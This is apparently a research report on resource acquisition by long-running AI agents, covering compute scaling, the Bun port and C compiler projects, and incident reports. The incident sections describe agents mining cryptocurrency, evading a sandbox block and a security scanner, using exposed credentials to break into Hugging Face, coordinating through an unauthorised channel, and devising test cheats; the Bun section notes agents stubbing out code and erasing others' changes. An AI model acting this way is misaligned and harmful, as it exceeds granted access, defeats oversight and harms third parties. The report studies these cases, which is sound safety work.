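The break-even lengths in the table count experiments, but experiments become less useful as a search goes on. SkyPilot's agent made 0.022 of its 0.029 improvement in the first 200 experiments. The next 500 added 0.007, and the last 210 added less than 0.0001. An agent with one GPU would finish 200 experiments in 20 hours. Doubling its compute would let it run about 350 in that time, which by interpolation would cut the error by 0.025 instead of 0.022. That is about an eighth more improvement from 73% more experiments. With three days, one GPU would be enough to reach the final result, and 15 more would only get the agent there sooner. Extra compute breaks even after an hour or so in this kind of search, but in a long enough run it stops improving the score.

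Results from other research agents flatten in the same way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested their system on 30 past data science competitions. With eight GPUs, it beat an average of 81.5% of human entrants after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. In *LLMZero* (2026), which used agents to find better ways of training models, one agent's scores stopped improving or fell towards the end of a budget of just under 700 GPU-hours. *ResearchGym* (2026) predicts that more compute would make the experiments in its benchmark faster but barely raise scores, although it did not test this.

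Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute part of the earlier plateaus to poor measurement. An agent that tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the best validation score will sometimes keep one that scored well only because of luck or a bug. They cite earlier work in which choosing the final entry by its true test score rather than its validation score raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Their system hides the test answers from the agents, scores every candidate the same way, and continues to improve with more compute. Extra GPUs therefore help an agent more when it can tell which of its experiments worked.

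Many agents would gain more from wasting less compute than from acquiring more. In ComputeWise, models spent only 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary experiments. Eliminating all the waste would give an agent 1.9 times as much useful compute, nearly as much as doubling its GPUs. ComputeWise gave five of the models software that removed more than 80% of the extra time they took to reach an answer.

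Planning mistakes can look like a shortage of compute. In a sample run from *PostTrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one H100 to improve a small model's programming. It started a training job that needed about 14.7 hours. The job timed out after 5.7 hours, 38% complete, and the agent had to train again in the remaining four hours. Either a second GPU or half as much training data would have cut the first job to about 7.4 hours.

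*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether agents that use more compute do better. It gave ten models six days to turn the same unfinished language model into an assistant. Each agent could use up to 1,000 GPU-hours on a shared cluster and spend up to $300 on its own model calls. GPU use did not predict results. Its correlation with people's ratings of the assistants was −0.21, and its correlation with progress on benchmarks was −0.01. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours, and people rated its assistant above those of two agents that had each used about 1,000.

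This does not show that compute was useless. The agents differed in skill and chose how much to use, and a weak agent that keeps retrying failed jobs uses a great deal. Huang and colleagues also note that, with ten models, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.65 in either direction. The results do show that GPU-hours were not the main limit. The two agents with the highest-rated assistants, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, left 239 and 698 GPU-hours unused but spent almost all of their money for model calls, with Grok running out on the fifth day, so they had more reason to want a larger budget for model calls than more GPUs.

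The agents spent much of their time getting training to run, and the most valuable improvement may have come from one of these repairs. After seven hours and 39 test jobs, GLM-5.3 gave up on a standard training program and wrote its own, which was about seven times as fast. Huang and colleagues do not report how long the writing took. If it took another seven hours, the agent would have recovered all 14 hours after completing training that would have taken the standard program a little over 16 hours, in a project that lasted 144. This was benign accumulation, and it let the agent do much more training with its own GPU allowance than a few borrowed machines would have added.

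### Can thinking replace compute?

An agent short of GPUs could compensate by designing fewer, better experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer increases its compute per researcher by σ%. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. When it is near 0, adding more of one input is nearly useless without more of the other.

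Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the staffing, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model uses raw research compute and gives 2.58, which would mean careful thought could replace much of it. Their second model measures compute by the number of experiments it allows at the scale of the largest current models, which grow every year. It gives −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean thought could replace almost none.

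Suppose that thinking and compute start out contributing equally to an agent's work. With σ at 2.58, doubling compute raises output by 47%, so spending 30 minutes to get that extra compute breaks even after about an hour and a half. With σ at zero, output depends only on the scarcer input, so doubling compute doubles output if compute is scarcer and adds nothing if thinking is. ComputeWise describes a run in which the model calls cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520, which suggests that compute is often the scarce input, though the unspent GPU-hours in the RSI Arena experiment suggest that sometimes it is not.

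Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both estimates, which rest on 27 observations. They also had to assume that every developer in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024, and the second estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption. The data describe whole companies over years, and a single agent has far less freedom to reorganise its work around a compute shortage.

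More recent economic models allow for both possibilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers and compute for training as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The same should apply to agents that use extra GPUs to run near-identical experiments.

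### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

Spending at OpenAI shows how much demand there is for this kind of work. TechRadar reports that the median researcher there spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, daily spending more than doubled, from $11,000 to $23,000. At the $3.49 per GPU-hour that the Athanor project paid, $23,000 would rent about 275 GPUs for 24 hours.

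These figures do not show that the extra compute is worthwhile. A failed run can cost as much as a successful one, and TechRadar notes that the accompanying rise in research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster. The spending is also on the agents themselves, so it is better evidence of the value of their labour than of the value of extra GPUs for their experiments.

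### Fixed budgets and resources that cost nothing

Most of these benchmarks fix the hardware, so agents have few resources to acquire. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents between 4 and 12 hours on assigned GPUs, without internet access, to build six parts of the software used to develop AI models. In one task, the agent has 12 hours to train a language model from scratch on four GPUs. It cannot get more GPUs, but it can write faster training code and so train a larger model in the time left. Spending two hours on this is worthwhile if the code makes the remaining ten hours at least 20% more productive.

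A fixed compute budget can also make outside compute more attractive. The research agent in *TasteVal* (2026) has 120 hours but only 40 GPU-hours on a single H100, so it can run no experiments for at least 80 hours. Looking for another GPU during those hours delays nothing, so c in the break-even formula is close to zero and even a small gain makes the search worthwhile. An agent that used another team's GPU would also avoid the GPU-hour limit, unless somebody metered that GPU too.

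In the RSI Arena experiment, the platform counted GPU-hours against each agent's budget but not ordinary memory. MiniMax M3.1 Flash ran four jobs on one machine, each using one GPU and reserving 120 GB of memory, which left four GPUs idle and blocked one of GLM-5.3's jobs. Over 24 hours, eight of the agents submitted 427 jobs that requested more than 64 GB per GPU. After Huang and colleagues noticed a sharp drop in cluster use, they capped memory at 64 GB per GPU. One minute later, Grok 4.7 changed its evaluation jobs from one GPU with 80 GB to two GPUs with 120 GB.

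Huang and colleagues report no sign that the agents meant to block one another, and the scheduler had allowed every request. The agents may simply have asked for more than they needed because it was free. The length of the project also mattered little, because a larger reservation takes no longer to request than a small one and would be just as worthwhile for a ten-minute job.

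## Observations of ordinary long-running coding and research agents

Agents on the research benchmarks worked within a budget set by the experimenter, while agents in ordinary use work on somebody's actual project. Two members of Anthropic's staff have described projects that teams of agents worked on for about two weeks. In both, mostly because a person had told them to, the agents built up notes, test results and lists of known errors that saved work later.

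| What an agent accumulates | What it takes | How it saves work | Earliest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and progress files | A few minutes per session | A fresh session need not rediscover the state of the project | The next session or context window |
| Tests | Writing and running them | They catch a broken change before other work builds on it | The next change to the same code |
| Scripts and tools | Writing and debugging them | One command replaces several | After enough uses |
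| Cached results | One slow computation | Later steps read the result instead of repeating the computation | The second use |
| Sub-agents | Instructing them and merging their work | Parts of the job proceed in parallel | As soon as the job can be divided |
| Saved permissions | One click | The agent stops waiting for approval | The next request |

A saved permission is therefore worthwhile in almost any session, while notes are a waste of time in a run that ends within one.

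### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, originally written in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The port took from 3 to 14 May 2026 and covered 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. About 50 automated workflows ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. He has worked at Anthropic since it bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own model. The Rust version is in use, however, as Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program.

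Before any agent translated a file, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needs each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a table for the translating agents. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting the rest. By the break-even formula, a three-hour delay in an 11-day project is worthwhile if it makes the remaining work a little over 1% faster. The guide probably sped up the work by much more than that, because a bad convention would have spread through more than a thousand files. However, nobody ran the port without a guide for comparison.

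The translation itself was quick. The commit log records about 796,000 added lines on 4 May, none of which worked yet, and the agents spent most of the next ten days getting the code to compile and pass Bun's tests. Agents would have got in one another's way if they had all run the compiler at once, so the workflow ran it at the start, saved about 16,000 errors to a file and divided them among 64 Claudes. Of these, 16 wrote fixes, 32 looked for faults in the fixes and 16 applied the corrections. Caching reduced the bill, since about 92% of the tokens the agents read came from a cache of text that the model had already processed.

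The most useful resource, Bun's test suite, existed before the port began. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version too, and on Linux they make about 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first full test run, the agents had cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23.

The agents' uninstructed actions were mostly shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get every part of the code to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Both habits stopped after he told the reviewing agents to reject such code. One placeholder remained, a block size of 64 where the original had 2,048. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. This was one of 19 known bugs that the port introduced, all since fixed.

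### Writing a C compiler in two weeks

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 that gave the agents more freedom. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can build the Linux kernel, at a cost of just under $20,000. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

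Carlini ran each agent in an endless loop. Each session started in a fresh container with no memory of the last, and lasted about 2.7 hours on average if the agents never paused. He therefore instructed the agents to keep extensive progress files. Suppose that a new session needs 20 minutes to get oriented without notes and five minutes with them, and that updating the notes takes five minutes. Over the 125 or so sessions that each agent averaged, it would spend about 10 hours updating notes and save about 31 hours of orientation.

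| Project | What the person's setup called for | What the agents chose |
|---|---|---|
| Bun port | The guide, the memory table, saved error lists, two reviewers for every change | Empty stand-ins, comments defending workarounds, commands that undid other agents' work |
| C compiler | The endless loop, progress files, a way to reserve tasks, tests, agents assigned to clean up code | Which task to do next, and running notes of failed approaches when stuck on a bug |

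The notes on failed approaches are the best example in either project of agents choosing to put effort into helping later work, although Carlini's instruction to keep progress files may have prompted the notes.

The clearest evidence that new infrastructure helped during a run comes from compiling the Linux kernel. When the agents first tried this, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler. Each agent could then look for a different bug, and progress resumed. However, this infrastructure was built by a person rather than by the agents.

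The agents often wasted work by rewriting functions that the project already had, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. They also spent hours running tests instead of making progress, which he attributes to their inability to tell time. He added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests. An agent that can't tell time also can't match its preparation to a deadline by itself.

### Controlled tests of tools and tests

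Neither project had a control group, but researchers have run controlled comparisons on shorter tasks. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) took an agent that could only run shell commands and told it to write scripts for its own use. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the share it solved rose from 59.8% to 63.0% with GPT-5 mini, from 65.0% to 68.4% with GPT-5, from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 74.2% to 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro. The average cost per problem rose by at most 12 cents and stayed under 70 cents. The standard error of the difference between two such runs is about three percentage points, so no single gain is convincing, but all four models improved.

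The scripts agents wrote were often simple. One edited files and printed a warning if it could not find the text to replace, whereas the standard command gives no warning when it changes nothing. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), agents used such tools mainly in later steps of the same problem. Self-made tools can therefore be worth making in a short task when they take only a step or two to write.

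Xia and colleagues found that agents did not make good tools unless they were asked after every step whether a new tool would help. They also argue against building all the tools at the start, because an agent first has to learn what the problem requires. The earlier calculation, which showed the largest gain from acquiring a resource at the beginning of a run, assumes that the agent already knows what it will need.

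There is less evidence on stored memory. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* describes SIGA, a system that uses records of earlier attempts to revise an agent's instructions and stored procedures between tasks, and keeps the revisions that score well. Its main comparison held the tools fixed, so the improvement came from the revised instructions and procedures. SIGA accumulates this guidance across tasks, though, and the gain within one task may be smaller.

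*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,000 runs and reports that writing tests had little effect on how many problems agents solved. On the same 500 problems, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 84% and solved 74%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2% and solved 72%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 98% and solved 63%. Because models differ in many other ways, the researchers also gave four models instructions that encouraged or discouraged writing tests. The instructions led agents to start or stop writing test files on 37% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of problems solved changed by at most 13 of 500, which was within chance, but the number of calls or tokens changed substantially for three of the models.

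A change of 13 problems is 2.6 percentage points, not far below the gains from self-made tools, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the agents ran each test file only about 1.5 times on average, and the files contained more statements that printed values than statements that checked them. Agents seem to have used the files mostly to see what a program was doing. An agent fixing one bug makes few later changes that a test could check, whereas Bun's tests checked thousands.

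Tests can help more when a system is built to use them. *REAgent* (2026) reports that even imperfect generated tests substantially improved results in its pipeline. It is unknown whether agent-written tests are worth the effort over years, and *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) calls for studies of how often developers later delete, rewrite or disable them.

### Usage data and saved permissions

Most sessions are too short for the agent to accumulate much. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four user prompts, each followed by around 10 actions and sometimes by more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Writing a helper script is usually a decision about how, so the agent would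 make it in most sessions. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with eight when the user controlled the details. The data exclude unattended runs, which make up a substantial share of use and are where long investments are most likely.

People also supervise complex work less closely. In Anthropic's February study of autonomy, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Users interrupted Claude because it was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17% of cases, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. These figures are the closest the usage data come to measuring unnecessary work, but the first includes hanging commands, which are faults rather than resource gathering.

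Users often give an agent lasting permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting Claude run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. Users approved 97% of the requests they saw, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

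Experienced users let Claude work without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking each action to watching the run. In August, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for many users. While it is on, the check reviews each action and suspends the broadest saved rules.

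An agent with a saved permission rule has more access than its current task requires, without having done anything to get it. Broad permissions also make acquisitive behaviour harder to identify, because an agent can do many things its user never had in mind without breaking any rule.

### The line between investing and taking

The projects and experiments show that investing within a task can already be worthwhile in runs of hours to days, and sometimes in much shorter ones. They do not show that the agents would also invest in resources nobody had assigned to them. Carlini's agents worked in containers without internet access, and Sumner's ran on one rented machine, so they had few outside resources within reach. People had also asked for most of the preparation, so the agents may have been following instructions more than judging what would be worthwhile.

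To tell ordinary investment from acquisitive behaviour in the record of a run, it helps to ask who the resource belongs to, whether the agent keeps it after the task, and whether it is more than the task needs.

| Case | Whose resource | Kept after the task | More than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress files in a project | The project owner's, used as instructed | Yes, where the owner can see them | No |
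| Tasks that agents reserved in the C compiler project | Shared among the agents | No, each agent released its task when it finished | No |
| Memory that agents reserved in the RSI Arena experiment | Shared, and the scheduler allowed it | No | Often |
| A saved rule allowing any Python command | The user's, granted by the user | Yes | Usually |
| A password from another team's files | The other team's | Possibly | Possibly not |

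The question of ownership matters most. Using the password would be acquisitive even if the agent used it only once, for a job that needed it, and didn't keep it. The other two questions help when the owner never said what was allowed. For example, a server that an agent starts for a test is part of the job, but if the agent leaves it running after reporting that the job is done, the owner is paying for something the task no longer needs.

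Like the agent that renamed its account, some agents in the Bun port overstepped without gaining anything. Several Claudes at first shared one working folder, and some ran commands that set aside or erased changes the others had not yet saved. Sumner then banned those commands and later split the work among four folders.

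## Incident reports: agents that took resources or access nobody had assigned

The agents that ported Bun and wrote the C compiler had few outside resources within reach. Developers have described three incidents in which agents gained access to computing power, credentials or systems that nobody had assigned to them. Each incident supports the argument about task length only if taking the resource could have raised the score and a shorter run would not have shown the same behaviour.

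### Cryptocurrency mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, a coding agent, diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining and in one case opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. A team affiliated with Alibaba had trained ROME by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results automated tests could check. The first warning came from a firewall, not from the training curves. Early one morning, the firewall flagged attempts by the training servers to reach internal systems, along with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred over several training runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

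No task had asked for or required any of this. Mining could not help a program pass its tests, so g is zero in the earlier formula and no run is long enough for mining to break even. Training would not have favoured it on average either. If 40% of attempts pass whether or not the agent mines, the attempts that include mining have an average advantage of 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0, before dividing by σ. If mining slowed the agent's own computations and cut the pass rate to 35%, the average would be −0.05, and training would discourage mining.

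The other two actions could in principle have helped, since internal systems might hold test files and an outside connection might supply information unavailable in the sandbox. *Let It Flow* does not report what the agent was looking for, how long it had been working, or whether those episodes scored well.

The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but it does not say what goal mining would have served. Imitation of training data is at least as plausible an explanation. Before reinforcement learning, ROME trained on text from about a million GitHub repositories, which probably included mining scripts and commands for opening remote connections. The alerts also came intermittently, with no clear pattern over time, whereas a behaviour that training rewarded should have become more common. The timing of the alerts is weak evidence,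 because a firewall detects only network traffic.

### An hour to get past a restriction

The incidents with OpenAI's long-running model, whose internal use the company paused, are more informative about the role of time. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results to a public GitHub repository. Its sandbox blocked access to GitHub, and earlier models had given up at this point, but this model spent an hour finding a way past the block and then published the result.

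The method was already finished, so the hour could not have improved it. If the model took submitting the result to be part of the job, it spent the hour completing the task as written and gained no resource for later use. It may also have forgotten the instruction about Slack, since OpenAI's models are known to forget instructions in long attempts. Neither explanation involves a benefit from acquiring access, though a model that had learned in training to persist would be more likely to spend the hour.

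In another task, the same model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were private, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked its credential, it disguised the credential and tried again, telling the user that this was to get around the scanner. The solutions could obviously have helped the model, but this gain, like the gain from finding an answer key, does not depend on a long run.

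OpenAI later replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. In one replay, the model noticed that a resource it had seen earlier was missing. It then logged into other machines belonging to its user, and tried and failed to log into machines belonging to other OpenAI employees. OpenAI says the model had no good reason to do this and rated the incident low severity. The model started searching after something had gone wrong, whereas an agent gathering resources as a planned investment would do so near the start of a run, where the earlier calculations put the largest gain.

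### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness can't be used to get the flag.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found that they could exchange messages through an internal service for installing software, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

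The agents obtained credentials that users had accidentally exposed online and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems. They gained administrator-level access to parts of those systems and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a workspace that a customer of another cloud company was renting.

The agents did this to cheat on the test. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, they had developed a universal cheat within four hours that let them work out the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag, so they spent days looking for a way to make the cheat appear legitimate. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain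 clues about the scorer.

OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and METR says an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise concludes that this work did not improve the agents' scores.

METR had a model classify the reasons 100 agents gave as they joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several reasons.

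| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was information about the scorer, and for about 30 it was solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

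### Whether shorter runs would have shown it

| What the agent sought | Setting | Time needed | Could it raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME: cryptocurrency | Training | Not stated | No |
| ROME: internal systems and an outside connection | Training | Not stated | Possibly |
| Long-running model: a way to publish its result | Internal evaluation | One hour | No |
| Long-running model: private solutions | Internal use | Not stated | Yes |
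| Long-running model: other machines | Replay of internal use | Not stated | Only if it found what was missing |
| ExploitGym agents: information about the scorer | Evaluation | More than two days | The agents thought so, wrongly |

The Hugging Face attack has the best-documented timeline. By METR's reconstruction, the first message on the agents' main message board was posted at about 23:00 on 8 July. An agent first got Hugging Face's servers to release private data nearly 54 hours later, at about 04:40 on 11 July. About 11 hours after that, agents were running their own commands on the servers. If OpenAI had stopped every agent after four hours and cleared the messages, it would probably have seen the unauthorised communication and the universal cheat, but not the break-in.

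No single agent had to run for 54 hours to take part, though, because agents passed their progress to one another in messages. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Agents that discovered the board on 11 July joined the attack very quickly, since others had already found the credentials and a way in. The time they needed to acquire access, c in the formulas, was close to zero. The relevant time was how long the shared record lasted, which can be far longer than any one run.

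The record was at first much like the progress files in the compiler project. OpenAI found that this kind of communication usually started when one agent left a note or file on an outside system as its own memory aid. Other agents then came across the notes and realised they could reply. Unlike the compiler agents, these agents kept their notes on a service that OpenAI had provided only for installing software.

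Smaller versions of the behaviour had appeared in training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. It reasoned for a long time and then tried, unsuccessfully, to get internet access. On 12 May, another agent left a message asking whether anyone had a missing data file, and the next day a third used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. An agent therefore needed a run of several days to combine many such steps into a break-in, but not to take a credential.

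Longer work seems to have increased the behaviour. OpenAI says that as agents used more reasoning effort, some turned to riskier, out-of-bounds strategies, and that agents using extremely high effort were the main drivers of the incident. But the fixed habit described earlier would also produce more of this behaviour over longer work, so only a higher rate per hour would show that agents respond to the time available.

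The effect of run length is hard to separate from that of task difficulty. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents rarely gave up on never-solved tasks, so they probably ran longer than agents that finished. The length of the runs, the difficulty of the tasks or both could explain why these agents looked for outside help.

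### Payoff learned in training

There is some direct evidence that training rewarded unauthorised access in the OpenAI models. After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that contributed to the internal research model. It found that agents had increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI says that this behaviour "was subsequently reinforced" and may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the cybersecurity tests.

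OpenAI gives one example in which it knows what reward the agent received. The agent, asked to recreate a software package, used a flaw in the testing interface to access the original, copied it into its submission and got a high reward. Its reasoning shows that it questioned whether this was allowed before going ahead.

The concentration on unsolved tasks also fits the payoff argument. If a training set includes tasks that are accidentally impossible, like the spreadsheet task, only attempts that reach something outside the sandbox pass. Training can therefore teach agents to look outside the sandbox even if few attempts succeed.

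Some agents in the July incident weighed risks against benefits, much as in the earlier calculations. One planned to tamper with the scoring process as it submitted its answer. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, and abandoned the plan. Agents that coordinated risky experiments on the system looked for volunteers with little budget left, who had less to lose.

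However, this evidence is mostly about cheating. Copying a finished package would be worthwhile in a short episode too. The attack contains one better example of an early acquisition that helped later. On 9 July, an agent looking for solutions broke into the cloud customer's workspace and found none. The agents kept the access because it gave them a more convenient route to the internet, and two days later they used the workspace as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. But the agent broke in to find answers, so this does not show that agents planned from the outset to gain access for later use.

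### Side effects of exploration, imitation and instructions

Much of what the agents did for one another would have lowered their own scores. Some deliberately risked breaking their own tasks to learn something that might help others. Rewarding each agent for its own result would discourage this behavior, as in the earlier shared-disk example.

Training agents to cooperate may explain this behaviour. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to one another and believes this led to unauthorised communication on tasks that agents were supposed to do alone. METR notes that agents may have mistaken requests on the message board for instructions. Volunteering was also not always selfless, since many volunteers thought they had no score to lose because the scorer would reject their answer whatever they did.

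Exploration is also part of the explanation. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and simply hoped to find something interesting. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". In METR's transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, which contradicts the Fortune article's suggestion that the models may not have regarded it as cheating. One agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering, but such scruples rarely stopped agents from taking part in the attack.

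Exploration and learned payoff can also work together. Training may have taught the model to look for a way around any obstacle, because this sometimes earned a reward. In the July tests, the same habit produced days of work that earned nothing. The mistaken belief about the scorer matters because an agent acts on the gain it expects, even if the developer has calculated that the acquisition is worthless.

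Of the three incidents, the Hugging Face attack is therefore the best evidence that training can reward unauthorised access. ROME's mining and the hour spent on publishing a result look more like side effects. None of the three shows that agents began taking resources because their episodes had passed a break-even length.

### Missing denominators, run lengths and rewards

Only the Hugging Face incident allows a rough estimate of how common the behaviour was. "Tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, so at most 6% used the message board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. An agent's likelihood of attacking therefore depended heavily on whether it had been in contact with other agents.

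*Let It Flow* does not report how many episodes involved mining or how many did not. OpenAI's account of its long-running model lists incidents but not the number of sessions. Without these counts, readers cannot tell how common the incidents were, and a rate of one in a hundred would mean something very different from one in a million.

METR knows that some agents could run for many days, but OpenAI redacted the exact budgets. An outside process also appears to have stopped many agents at once on 12 July, so their run lengths do not show when they would have finished. Without the exact budgets, nobody outside OpenAI can compare agents given a day with agents given a week.

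The largest gap is the lack of reward data. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR's general proposal for such investigations includes asking whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that reinforced it. OpenAI's statement that training reinforced the probing does not compare rewards for attempts with and without probing. If OpenAI has kept those rewards and the length of each attempt, it could check whether probing earned more reward in long attempts than in short ones.

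## Studies of managers: tenure, time horizon and empire-building

The incident reports don't include how long each agent had or what reward it earned. Economists have at least rough measures of both for company managers, who control other people's resources for a limited time and are accountable for the results. Some managers expect to stay for years and others know when they will leave, so researchers can test whether the time a manager has left affects what they build.

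### Growing a firm for the manager's benefit

*Empire-building* means growing a firm beyond the size that serves its owners best. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) explained why managers might do this. He defined free cash flow as the cash left once a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Owners would do better if managers paid this cash out, but managers have reasons to keep it. Growth puts more resources under their control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and a growing firm has more senior posts to offer as promotions. Funding projects from the firm's own cash also lets managers avoid the scrutiny that comes with raising money from investors.

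Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, which left the companies with a lot of cash when they needed to shrink. They kept exploring, although estimates of the value of what they found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought retailers, mining companies and makers of office equipment, which were among the least successful acquisitions of the decade. Jensen argued that debt restrains managers better than a promise of dividends, because a firm can cut its dividend, but lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it misses a debt payment.

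In Jensen's account, managers benefit directly from the size of their firms. A chief executive whose pay rises with sales therefore gains from buying a retailer even in her last year on the job. Similarly, an agent whose score counts everything it holds at the end gains from acquiring resources even late in the episode.

In *Management entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny describe a motive closer to Bostrom's instrumental goals. A chief executive who expands the firm in directions that suit her own talents becomes more expensive to replace. Suppose the firm's annual return on assets is two percentage points higher under her than it would be under any successor. Replacing her would then cost the owners $20 million a year if the firm has $1 billion in assets and $60 million if it has $3 billion. The larger this loss, the more latitude she can demand.

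In *CEO Investment Cycles*, Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2016) found that firms grow with their chief executives' tenure. New chief executives sell or close more of the firm. Later in their tenure, disinvestment falls and investment rises, so assets and employment grow until a successor starts the cycle again. The swing in investment is of the same order of magnitude as those caused by business cycles or financial constraints. Pan and colleagues attribute it mostly to conflicts between managers and owners, because the quantity of investment rises over a tenure while its quality falls. They argue that chief executives gain control over time, which makes expansion easier.

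### The last years in the job

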